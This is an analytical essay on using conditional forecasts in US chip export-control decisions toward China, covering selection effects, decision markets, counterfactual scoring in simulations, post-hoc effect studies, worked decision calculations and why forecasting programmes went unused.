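Published estimates also need to be checked for overlap before anyone averages them. For example, the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates of chip smuggling share some of their modelling, so an official who weights them equally is partly counting CNAS's assumptions three times.

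## Separating the effect of the move from its circumstances

Both forecasts in a conditional pair can be accurate and still mislead the official who asked for them. Governments tend to tighten controls when relations are already bad, and bad relations make retaliation more likely whether or not the government acts. Because of this selection effect, the difference between the two forecasts combines the effect of the control with the effect of the bad relations.

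### How a correct pair misleads

Suppose relations with a rival are tense half the time and calm the other half. The government tightens its controls on 80% of tense occasions and 20% of calm ones. Over 100 occasions, this might happen:

| Relations | Government | Occasions | Retaliation follows | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Tightens | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Tense | Doesn't tighten | 10 | 5 | 50% |
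| Calm | Tightens | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Calm | Doesn't tighten | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Retaliation follows 26 of the 50 tightenings and 9 of the 50 occasions without one. A well-calibrated forecaster who doesn't know the state of relations would therefore put the chance of retaliation at 52% with a tightening and 18% without. Tightening itself raises the chance by only 10 points, whether or not relations are tense. The rest of the 34-point gap arises because most tightenings happen when relations are tense, though an official would naturally read the whole gap as the effect of tightening.

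The gap can even have the wrong sign. If tightening lowered the chance of retaliation by 10 points in each state (from 60% to 50% when relations are tense and from 20% to 10% when they are calm), the correct forecasts would be 42% with tightening and 28% without it. The official would wrongly conclude that the control makes retaliation more likely.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses the standard notation for this distinction. P(A|B) is the chance of A if you observe B, and P(A|do(B)) is the chance of A if you make B happen. In the first example, P(retaliation|tighten) is 52%, but P(retaliation|do(tighten)) is 40%, the average of 60% and 20%. Without tightening, the two figures are 18% and 30%.

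The decision itself can also reveal something. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, imagines forecasts of nuclear war if President Trump does or doesn't enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Declaring one would suggest that he was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, so the forecast would rise for reasons unrelated to the no-fly zone. A surprise chip control could similarly make forecasters expect new tariffs. (The forecasts of an AI treaty with and without a TikTok ban could have differed for the same reason.)

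### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make each forecast conditional on the circumstances as well as the move. In the example, forecasters would answer four questions instead of two, and the official would see 60% against 50% and 20% against 10%. Only one of the four combinations will occur, so the other three forecasts will be annulled, and it will take longer to learn how accurate the forecasters are. Somebody also has to define "tense", for example by whether either government raised tariffs on the other in the previous 60 days. The definition has to use the period before the move, because a new control can itself make relations tense.

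Forecasters can separate the effect of a move from its circumstances only if they know which circumstances matter. Gleditsch (2022) argues in *One without the Other?* that forecasters can improve their predictions by thinking about how governments make decisions. The forecasting question should specify anything that makes a government more likely to act and also makes its rival more likely to respond.

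A second remedy is to ask forecasters just before the decision, when everyone can see whether relations are tense. But by then officials have usually finished the rule, and they may still know things that the forecasters don't. Asking outsiders about an imminent chip control could also warn Chinese companies to stockpile.

Third, the official can ask about a move that happens for unrelated reasons. For example, a court might strike down an exemption on procedural grounds, so that exporters need licences. Forecasters could infer little about the president's mood from the ruling. But such events are rare, so nearly all of these forecasts would be annulled. Beijing might also respond more mildly to a court ruling than to a deliberate act by the president.

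The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise be made. This sacrifices less than randomly imposing changes that nobody wanted. In the example, 80% of the rejected controls would come from tense periods, so retaliation would follow 42% of the rejections (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). Subtracting that from the 52% retaliation rate for controls that go ahead gives the correct effect of 10 points.

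The question has to specify that the control was rejected at random, though. If it asks only what happens without a control, ordinary cases far outnumber the random rejections, and the forecast rises only from 18% to 19%. At a 5% rejection rate, Washington would also have had only about a one-in-four chance of rejecting at least one of the six chip controls since October 2022. And a commerce secretary seems unlikely to tell Congress that a national-security control was rejected at random.

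Looking at a short window after the move can help when none of this is possible. China twice announced new mineral controls within three days of an American chip control. Relations rarely change much in three days, so the chip controls very probably prompted the announcements. But if the commerce ministry already had its measures ready, as Combs suspects, it might have announced them a few weeks later anyway. The short window is therefore better evidence that the chip controls affected when China acted than that they affected whether it acted.

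### Decision markets

A decision market gets conditional forecasts from people who bet money on them. Traders buy and sell contracts on the outcome under each option, and when the government chooses one, bets on the others are cancelled and refunded. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of moving American troops. One price gives the chance of war if the troops move, another gives the chance if they don't, and an official compares the two. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

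Dynomight argues that the prices can be wrong even if the market makes the decision itself. Suppose a market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, and a contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and traders may find out which before the market closes. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If they learn that B always lands heads, its price rises, the market flips it, and the buyer gets $1. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price falls, the market flips A, and the buyer gets a refund.

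Bolton Bailey tried a version of this with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Before that, the traders had bid B far above A, as Hanson acknowledges in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. But the closing prices were right, because by then everybody knew what B was.

Hanson replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then arrives, and somebody decides after that. A government can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing exactly when it will decide. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a market at each possible date with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson also tried many patterns of uncertainty about whether a company should fire its chief executive, and found that the bias rarely changed which option looked better.

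*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes that reassurance. It notes that earlier critics relied on contrived examples with an outside cause, so Hanson could answer that the market should take over the decision.

Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a company choosing a chief executive, but much less so for export controls. Officials would have to trade on secret intelligence, and Beijing could read the prices. Announcing when the decision would be made would also tell Chinese companies how long they had to stockpile.

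Changing the payouts doesn't solve the problem either. Dynomight proves this by imagining two traders who agree about everything that will happen if the market price ends up high enough for the bet to stand. They disagree only about what the option would do if the bet is cancelled. Since neither can win or lose money in that case, both should pay the same price, so the price can't reveal that they disagree about the option's overall effect.

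### Why forecasters may steer the choice

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to influence which forecast gets scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. The expert does better by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert earns a reward for improving A's forecast.

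Chen and colleagues prove that an expert always does best by forecasting honestly only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The manager must also divide each score by that chance. If an option has a 5% chance, its score counts 20 times as much, so on average (0.05 × 20 = 1) the expert gains nothing by changing how likely it is to be chosen. The proof covers an expert who considers one forecast at a time, and it doesn't rule out misleading others now to profit later.

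The drawback is that the manager must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Reducing the chance of such a choice raises the possible payout. If the chance is one in a thousand, the manager has to multiply the score by a thousand. Chen, Kash and Ruberry propose asking a single expert for a recommendation instead, and show how to reward the expert for naming the option the decision-maker would prefer, without randomising. But an official who does this gives up the combined knowledge of a group.

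These results assume that the forecasters don't care which option wins, but in export policy many do. A chipmaker that opposed a control could bid up the price of "retaliation if the government tightens". If this scared officials into dropping the control, the chipmaker would get its money back, which is why *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this manipulation as costless after the fact. Other traders could profit by betting against the chipmaker, but only if the control went ahead.

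Small markets are probably the most vulnerable to manipulation. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites a study in which manipulated prices lasted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders. Suspicion of manipulation was also harmful in an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021). Managers who suspected it underused the market's information and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

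For chip controls, a private survey of forecasters with no stake in the decision seems better than a public market because it is harder for an interested company to distort, though it doesn't remove the selection effect.

### Forecasting in worlds that can run twice

No one can score a forecast of what would have happened if the United States had not restricted chip exports in October 2022, but researchers can score such forecasts in a simulation, because they can rerun it with a different decision. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS, which was planned to begin in July 2018 (Intelligence Community News, *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*). IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines a counterfactual forecast as a statement about what would have happened in different circumstances. Analysts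 make such statements whenever they conclude that a better method would have prevented a failure.

In IARPA's FOCUS program, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, and researchers could compare their predictions with what happened. IARPA reports that the program improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no scores. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) reports that research in simulated worlds supported an earlier real-world finding that the best forecasters' probabilities are surprisingly well calibrated.

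*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used the same approach to test AI models. The models read a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. The researchers then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as making one civilisation a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game continue. Each version produced its own outcome, so the researchers could score both forecasts in a conditional pair.

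All nine models showed a small positive "intervention gain", averaging between 0.013 and 0.062, which suggests that they made some use of what they were told about the change. But in a check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the change itself apparently made the forecasts worse, rather than the conditional wording. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the wording was conditional but nothing had changed. When a civilisation really became a republic, the score was 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

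Models that did well in the game Freeciv also tended to do well on real-world questions, but the correlation was moderate (0.43) and covered only ordinary forecasts. Freeciv's computer opponents also follow fixed rules, whereas Chinese officials can change their strategy after seeing an American control. Lee and colleagues call their work on changed worlds a demonstration.

### Disciplined counterfactuals

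Outside simulations, people's politics tend to shape their guesses about what would have happened without a move. Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class III*, describes asking experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no, so consistently that the question worked as a measure of ideology. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly been assassinated in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him. Tetlock compares this to an experiment in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

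One possible check on forecasts of what would have happened without a move is to trust the people who correctly predicted what happened after it. Tetlock suggests that forecasters who foresaw Iraq's sectarian conflict after the American invasion might also have been better at predicting what would have happened in Iraq without the invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that this depends on whether the two forecasts need the same knowledge. In AI policy, someone who correctly predicts Washington's next chip control may have no special knowledge of Beijing.

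Scoblic and colleagues instead propose writing down how much a changed past would alter each side's forecast of the future. They interviewed 15 experts on US-China relations and sorted opinion into four schools, according to how aggressive and capable each thought China was. They then estimated each school's forecasts for five possible futures and recalculated them for four changes to history.

The forecasts hardly changed when forecasters considered a different past. Those most worried about China put the chance that it would "lash out militarily" within ten years at 39%, and at only 32% if Taiwan had spent more on its defence in the past. The forecast chance of a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan was just 3 points lower if the United States hadn't invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

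Scoblic and colleagues estimated these numbers from what the experts had said and written, so they show what those beliefs imply rather than what would have happened. Such estimates are still useful before an argument about policy. An official could ask supporters and opponents of the 2022 controls how many AI chips Huawei would make today without them. If both sides gave similar numbers, their disagreement would be about something else, such as whether the controls were worth the cost to American companies.

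### Estimating the effect afterwards

Once a control has been in force for a few years, researchers can look for companies that it affected and similar ones that it didn't. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

effect = change among affected companies − change among comparison companies.

It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the control.

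*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers Washington had put on the Entity List or similar lists with other suppliers of about the same size in the same industry. The affected suppliers lost an extra 2.5% of their market value, an average of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment fell too. They also dropped some Chinese customers who weren't on any list, and didn't replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries in the next three years. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States.

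The comparison with similar suppliers removes much of the effect of bad relations, which would have hurt both groups. It may still overstate the damage, because if a Chinese customer moved from an affected American supplier to an unaffected one, the gap between them would grow by more than the first supplier lost. The share prices also reflect what investors expected, so the $130 billion is partly a forecast.

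CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. This is compatible with the losses, since a company can lose sales and keep its research budget. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in investment. But the AI boom could have hidden some harm by raising the chip companies' revenue. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead* argues that the controls should be judged by whether American companies stay ahead of their foreign competitors, not by lost sales.

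Studies differ on whether American restrictions increase or reduce innovation by Chinese companies. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being placed on the Entity List raised patent applications and research spending. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because the companies worked less with American inventors. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found no significant effect from sanctions, although American tariffs on Chinese exports reduced research spending.

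Selection effects could explain some of the disagreement. Washington may list companies because they are advancing quickly, and such companies would probably have filed more patents anyway. Zhang and colleagues' sample also leaves out Huawei, which isn't publicly traded. A company that stops filing joint patents with Americans may know as much as it did before, which is a separate weakness in Cao and colleagues' result.

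Liu and colleagues' study of the 2007 rule has a better comparison group, since the US government had originally planned to control both sets of products. However, affected companies' patent applications rose by 65% in technologies related to the controlled products and also by 42% in other technologies. Liu and colleagues think the companies were adapting broadly to the loss of their imports. The same pattern could appear if those companies were going to grow faster anyway for some other reason, although the study controls for their earlier sales growth and patenting.

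None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls. The controls applied to all of China at once, so there was no unaffected group of Chinese companies that needed the same chips to use as a comparison. Jin and colleagues instead compared Chinese and American developers of open models in the five weeks before and after each of four policy dates. One of the four was for the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. They also had to use the time of day to guess where developers were, and counted any activity before 6 p.m. as Chinese. If their clock was set to universal time, that includes the European working day and the morning in New York, so some of the increase they attributed to Chinese developers may have come from Europeans or Americans.

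A forecaster estimating the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips should probably give the most weight to Liu and colleagues, because the rule they studied also cut companies off from products rather than from American inventors. The new rule allows a better comparison than the 2022 controls did, since some Chinese companies rented far more computing power abroad than others. We think there is a 70% chance that the heaviest renters will increase their orders of Chinese chips by more than the rest by the end of 2027. For researchers to check this fairly, somebody should record now how much each company rents and how fast its orders were growing before the rule.

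## Using the forecast in a decision

An official who has estimated how a control would change a rival's behaviour still has to decide whether to impose it. Suppose Washington is considering tighter chip controls in the weeks before 27 January 2027, when China's suspension of its minerals ban expires. The values and probabilities in this example are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

If the ban returns, Beijing will also check American buyers of graphite more strictly, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Even while the ban is suspended, exporters still need Chinese licences for the minerals it covered, as Mining Technology points out. Yet CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* quotes a White House fact sheet that promised "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023".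 An official who took that literally would compare the ban with free trade instead of licensed trade, and so overestimate the harm its return would do.

### Whether to tighten

Tightening would be worth 15 units if nobody got around it. Circumvention removes a third of that, which leaves 10. A restored ban would cost 40. Forecasters give a 35% chance that the ban will return if Washington tightens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The expected results are

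tighten: 10 − (0.35 × 40) = −4

don't tighten: 0 − (0.10 × 40) = −4.

The two choices tie because the gain of 10 equals the added expected loss (0.25 × 40), so a small change in any one estimate would make one choice better. Tightening is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a ban by less than 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percentage points.

| Changed estimate | Tighten | Don't tighten | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
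| Ban 30% likely after tightening | −2 | −4 | Tighten |
| Ban 40% likely after tightening | −6 | −4 | Don't tighten |
| Ban 15% likely without tightening | −4 | −6 | Tighten |
| Circumvention removes a fifth | −2 | −4 | Tighten |
| Circumvention removes half | −6.5 | −4 | Don't tighten |

In the third row, bad relations can be a reason to go ahead, because the control adds less to the risk if the ban is likely to return anyway. If part of the 25-point gap is a selection effect, the official should tighten.

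### How much forecasting to pay for

Better forecasts look valuable when the choice is this close. The most they could be worth is their value to an official who knows exactly what Beijing will do in either case, assuming that tightening never prevents a ban that would otherwise come.

| What Beijing will do | Probability | Tighten | Don't tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the ban either way | 10% | −30 | −40 |
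| Restore it only if Washington tightens | 25% | −30 | 0 |
| Leave it suspended either way | 65% | 10 | 0 |

This official would tighten except when tightening causes the ban, and could expect

(0.10 × −30) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.65 × 10) = 3.5.

That is 7.5 units better than −4, so perfect foresight is worth 7.5 units. (It would be worth more if tightening sometimes prevented a ban.)

Real forecasting is worth less. Suppose two weeks of role-plays and expert forecasts are equally likely to move the estimated gap to 15 points or to 35. At 15, the official tightens the controls and gains 4 units over doing nothing. At 35, the official leaves them alone and gains nothing, so the exercise is worth 2 units on average. If the benefit of tightening builds up evenly over two years, a two-week delay reduces it by about 0.2 units, so the exercise is well worth running. But if a restored ban did only 20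 units of harm, the official would tighten at any gap below 50 points, so the same exercise couldn't change the choice and would be worth nothing.

Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, quote RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost trillions of dollars. Matheny thinks one percentage point of extra accuracy in forecasting such strategies would be worth tens of billions. That is right if the extra point means one fewer disastrous decision in a hundred, but not if the government does the same thing despite the better forecast.

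### If the ban comes back

So far Washington has kept its control whatever China does. It could instead withdraw the control if the ban returns, giving up the 10 units. Of the bans that follow tightening, 10 in 35 would have come anyway, perhaps over tariffs, and withdrawing a chip control might not end those. So assume that withdrawal gets the ban suspended again 70% of the time, after it has done 10 units of damage, and otherwise achieves nothing:

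keep the control: 10 − 40 = −30

withdraw it: −(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = −19.

Withdrawal is the better reply, so tightening is now worth (0.65 × 10) + (0.35 × −19) = −0.15, well above the −4 for leaving the controls alone. Being able to back down seems to decide the original choice in favour of tightening.

But Beijing can make the same calculation. If it expects Washington to withdraw the control, it has more reason to restore the ban. The same tactic got the American subsidiaries rule suspended in 2025. If the chance of a ban after tightening exceeds 48%, Washington does better to leave the controls unchanged. The official should therefore keep any plan to withdraw the control secret, and should ask forecasters to assume that Beijing suspects it.

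### Signposts, dates and a fallback

The trade truce expires on 10 January, more than two weeks before the ban is due to return. An official can use that time by listing in advance what might happen, how each event would change the forecasts, and what the government would then choose.

| By 11 January | Chance | Ban if Washington doesn't tighten | Ban if it tightens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
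| The governments extend the truce | 70% | 5% | 25% | Tighten |
| The truce lapses | 10% | 45% | 65% | Tighten |
| They extend it, but Beijing publicly ties the ban to new chip controls | 20% | 10% | 55% | Don't tighten |

The rows' averages, weighted by each row's probability, have to equal today's forecasts of 10% and 35%, or the forecasters have contradicted themselves. In this table, waiting gives an 80% chance of tightening with a gain of 2 units, an expected gain of 1.6 units. The five-week delay reduces that by about 0.5 units, and the role-plays can run in the meantime.

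Each signpost needs a date and a public source, like any other forecasting question. "Relations deteriorate" is too vague, because officials' judgment of whether it has happened will depend on whether they want the control. The plan to tighten after the truce lapses also makes sense only if the ban is the main thing at risk. If Beijing might also respond with new restrictions on rare earths, the official has to include the harm from those.

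If Washington tightens, the next date for revision is 28 January, when the ban would be back in force. The fallback might be to rely on stored metal for 60 days and then offer to withdraw the control. Building that reserve may be worth more than any forecast. If it cut the loss from a ban from 40 units to 30, tightening would be worth −0.5 even without the option to withdraw, 3.5 units better than either choice was before. Buying has to start during the suspension because Chinese exporters need time to get licences.

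### When the rivals are other AI companies

A company deciding whether to hold back a model can do a similar calculation, but it usually has several rivals, and a release by any one of them can turn the delay into a loss. Suppose a six-week delay gains the company 5 units, mostly from fixing a dangerous flaw, if no rival releases a comparable model in that time. If a rival does, people can misuse that model instead and customers leave, so the delay loses the company 4 units. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of at least one such release is below 5 ÷ (5 + 4), or about 56%.

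If one rival has a 20% chance of releasing, the delay is worth 3.2 units. If there are four such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, and the delay loses 0.3 units. Rivals often aren't independent, because the same safety scare or chip shortage can hold them all back, which would lower the 59%.

Restricting the model to vetted customers is a middle course. If restricting gains 3 units when no rival releases and loses 1 when any does, its expected value is 2.2 units with one rival and 0.6 with four. So the company should delay if it has one rival and restrict if it has four.

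A rival can't train a new leading model in six weeks, but it can release a finished one early. The company therefore needs to review its choice every week and give somebody the authority to change it within a day. Signs that a rival may be about to release a model include opening a preview to customers or publishing safety tests for an unreleased model. If a rival publishes the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability, the release can't be undone, and the company should probably end the delay. It shouldn't count on rivals copying its restraint, since none appeared to have matched Anthropic's delay in the first five days.

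### Why officials leave forecasts unused

American intelligence agencies have had good forecasts for years and hardly used them. From 2010 to 2020 they ran a prediction market on their classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, trading points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that the market's probabilities were, on average, 0.114 closer to the truth than those from the agencies' written analysis, though David Mandel wrote in a commentary that it was too soon to tell. Yet one official estimated that analysts had cited the market in perhaps 10 to 20 finished reports in total (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

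Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national-security professionals what had gone wrong. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Difficulty using the platforms and difficulty understanding the methods each came up in only 8%. All 25 knew about the platforms, so ignorance is probably a bigger obstacle among officials in general.

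One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, and it would be true of the chip decision if a ban did 20 units of harm, but not if it did 40. Analysts could deal with this objection by reporting the threshold along with the forecast, so that an official who distrusts the 35% figure can still use the advice. They could write, for example, "tighten unless you think it raises the chance of a ban by more than 25 points".

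Words such as "likely" are too imprecise for this calculation. Under American intelligence standards, "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%, according to Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*. That range is as wide as the gap on which the chip decision depends. Most of the officials they interviewed preferred percentages, and one suggested rounding to the nearest five. Rounding is sensible for a briefing, but the calculation should use the original numbers because rounding both forecasts can change the gap by up to five points.

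The bureaucratic obstacles are harder to remove. A crowd forecast can give a junior analyst as much weight as a senior one, and it leaves a record of who was wrong. Philip Tetlock told a June 2026 panel that high-status experts have little reason to give numbers because "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). More accurate AI forecasters may not help much. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes an experiment in which people with national-security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm, and ended up less accurate.

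Many of the officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues thought a senior "champion" could change the incentives, for example by asking to see the crowd forecast in every briefing. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others feared this would become box-ticking. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) take a gentler approach in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, presenting forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods.

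It is still unclear whether decisions improve when officials do use forecasts. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold complains that philanthropists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. The chief executive also wrote that conditional forecasts of policies are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. These claims may be true, but outsiders can't check them, and their author has an obvious interest in making them.

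### From Foretell to a read-only archive

Three institutions ran the programme behind many of the forecasts about Chinese chips in about four years. Georgetown University started it as Foretell. In February 2022 a University of Maryland laboratory, with the software company Cultivate Labs, relaunched it as INFER and planned two more platforms for government staff. RAND then took over and launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). As late as May 2025, RAND wanted it to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions" (RAND, 2025).

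The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed. The notice on its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts but gives no reason. Another American programme, DevLab's *Civic Space*, forecast government pressure on civil society abroad. It reported losing its funding in February 2025, after the Trump administration cancelled a Defense Department research scheme and dismantled the US Agency for International Development. RAND's programme may or may not have closed for similar reasons.

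Britain's equivalent, Cosmic Bazaar, began in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast anonymously, comment on one another's reasoning, and compete only for a place in the rankings. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). INFER was then about to ask its own crowd the same questions and compare the forecasts. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which houses the programme, still lists crowd forecasting among its projects.

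The British programme belongs to the office that sets professional standards for the government's intelligence analysts. The American prediction market never found a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought that running a finished system wasn't their job, and the money ran out in 2020. Having a permanent owner probably helps explain why the British programme lasted. But its survival doesn't show that it was useful, and the published figures cover only the numbers of forecasters and forecasts, not whether the forecasts changed any decisions.

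### Secrecy and records

Beijing can also benefit from a forecast made for Washington. If Chinese officials learned that Washington would tighten only when the forecast gap was below 25 points, they could try to push the gap above 25 with a well-timed threat. The values are therefore more sensitive than the probabilities. An official can ask outside forecasters about twenty possible American moves, so that the list doesn't reveal which one is coming, and keep the 15, the 40 and the threshold inside the government.

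Running the whole exercise on a classified network would be safer but would exclude many good forecasters. Of the 18 people who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. Withholding classified information from the forecasters may reduce accuracy only slightly, since fp21 found research in which people with classified access did no better than outsiders. A small cleared group can then adjust the outsiders' forecasts for any relevant intelligence.

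The record of the decision should include the options, both forecasts in each conditional pair, the reasons for them, the values, the signposts and the fallback. An office should keep this record, because the people who made the decision will leave. For example, a forecast made now about Chinese chipmaking at the end of 2029 will come due under a different president, and probably after everyone who used it has changed jobs.

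The reasons behind a forecast are the part most easily lost. Forecasters on RAND's platform and its predecessors wrote 183,752 explanations of their forecasts, but the archive's list of preserved material includes only the leaderboards and the scored questions with the crowd's probabilities. Someone planning the next control on lithography machines can still look up the crowd's 37%, but may not be able to find out why forecasters gave that probability.
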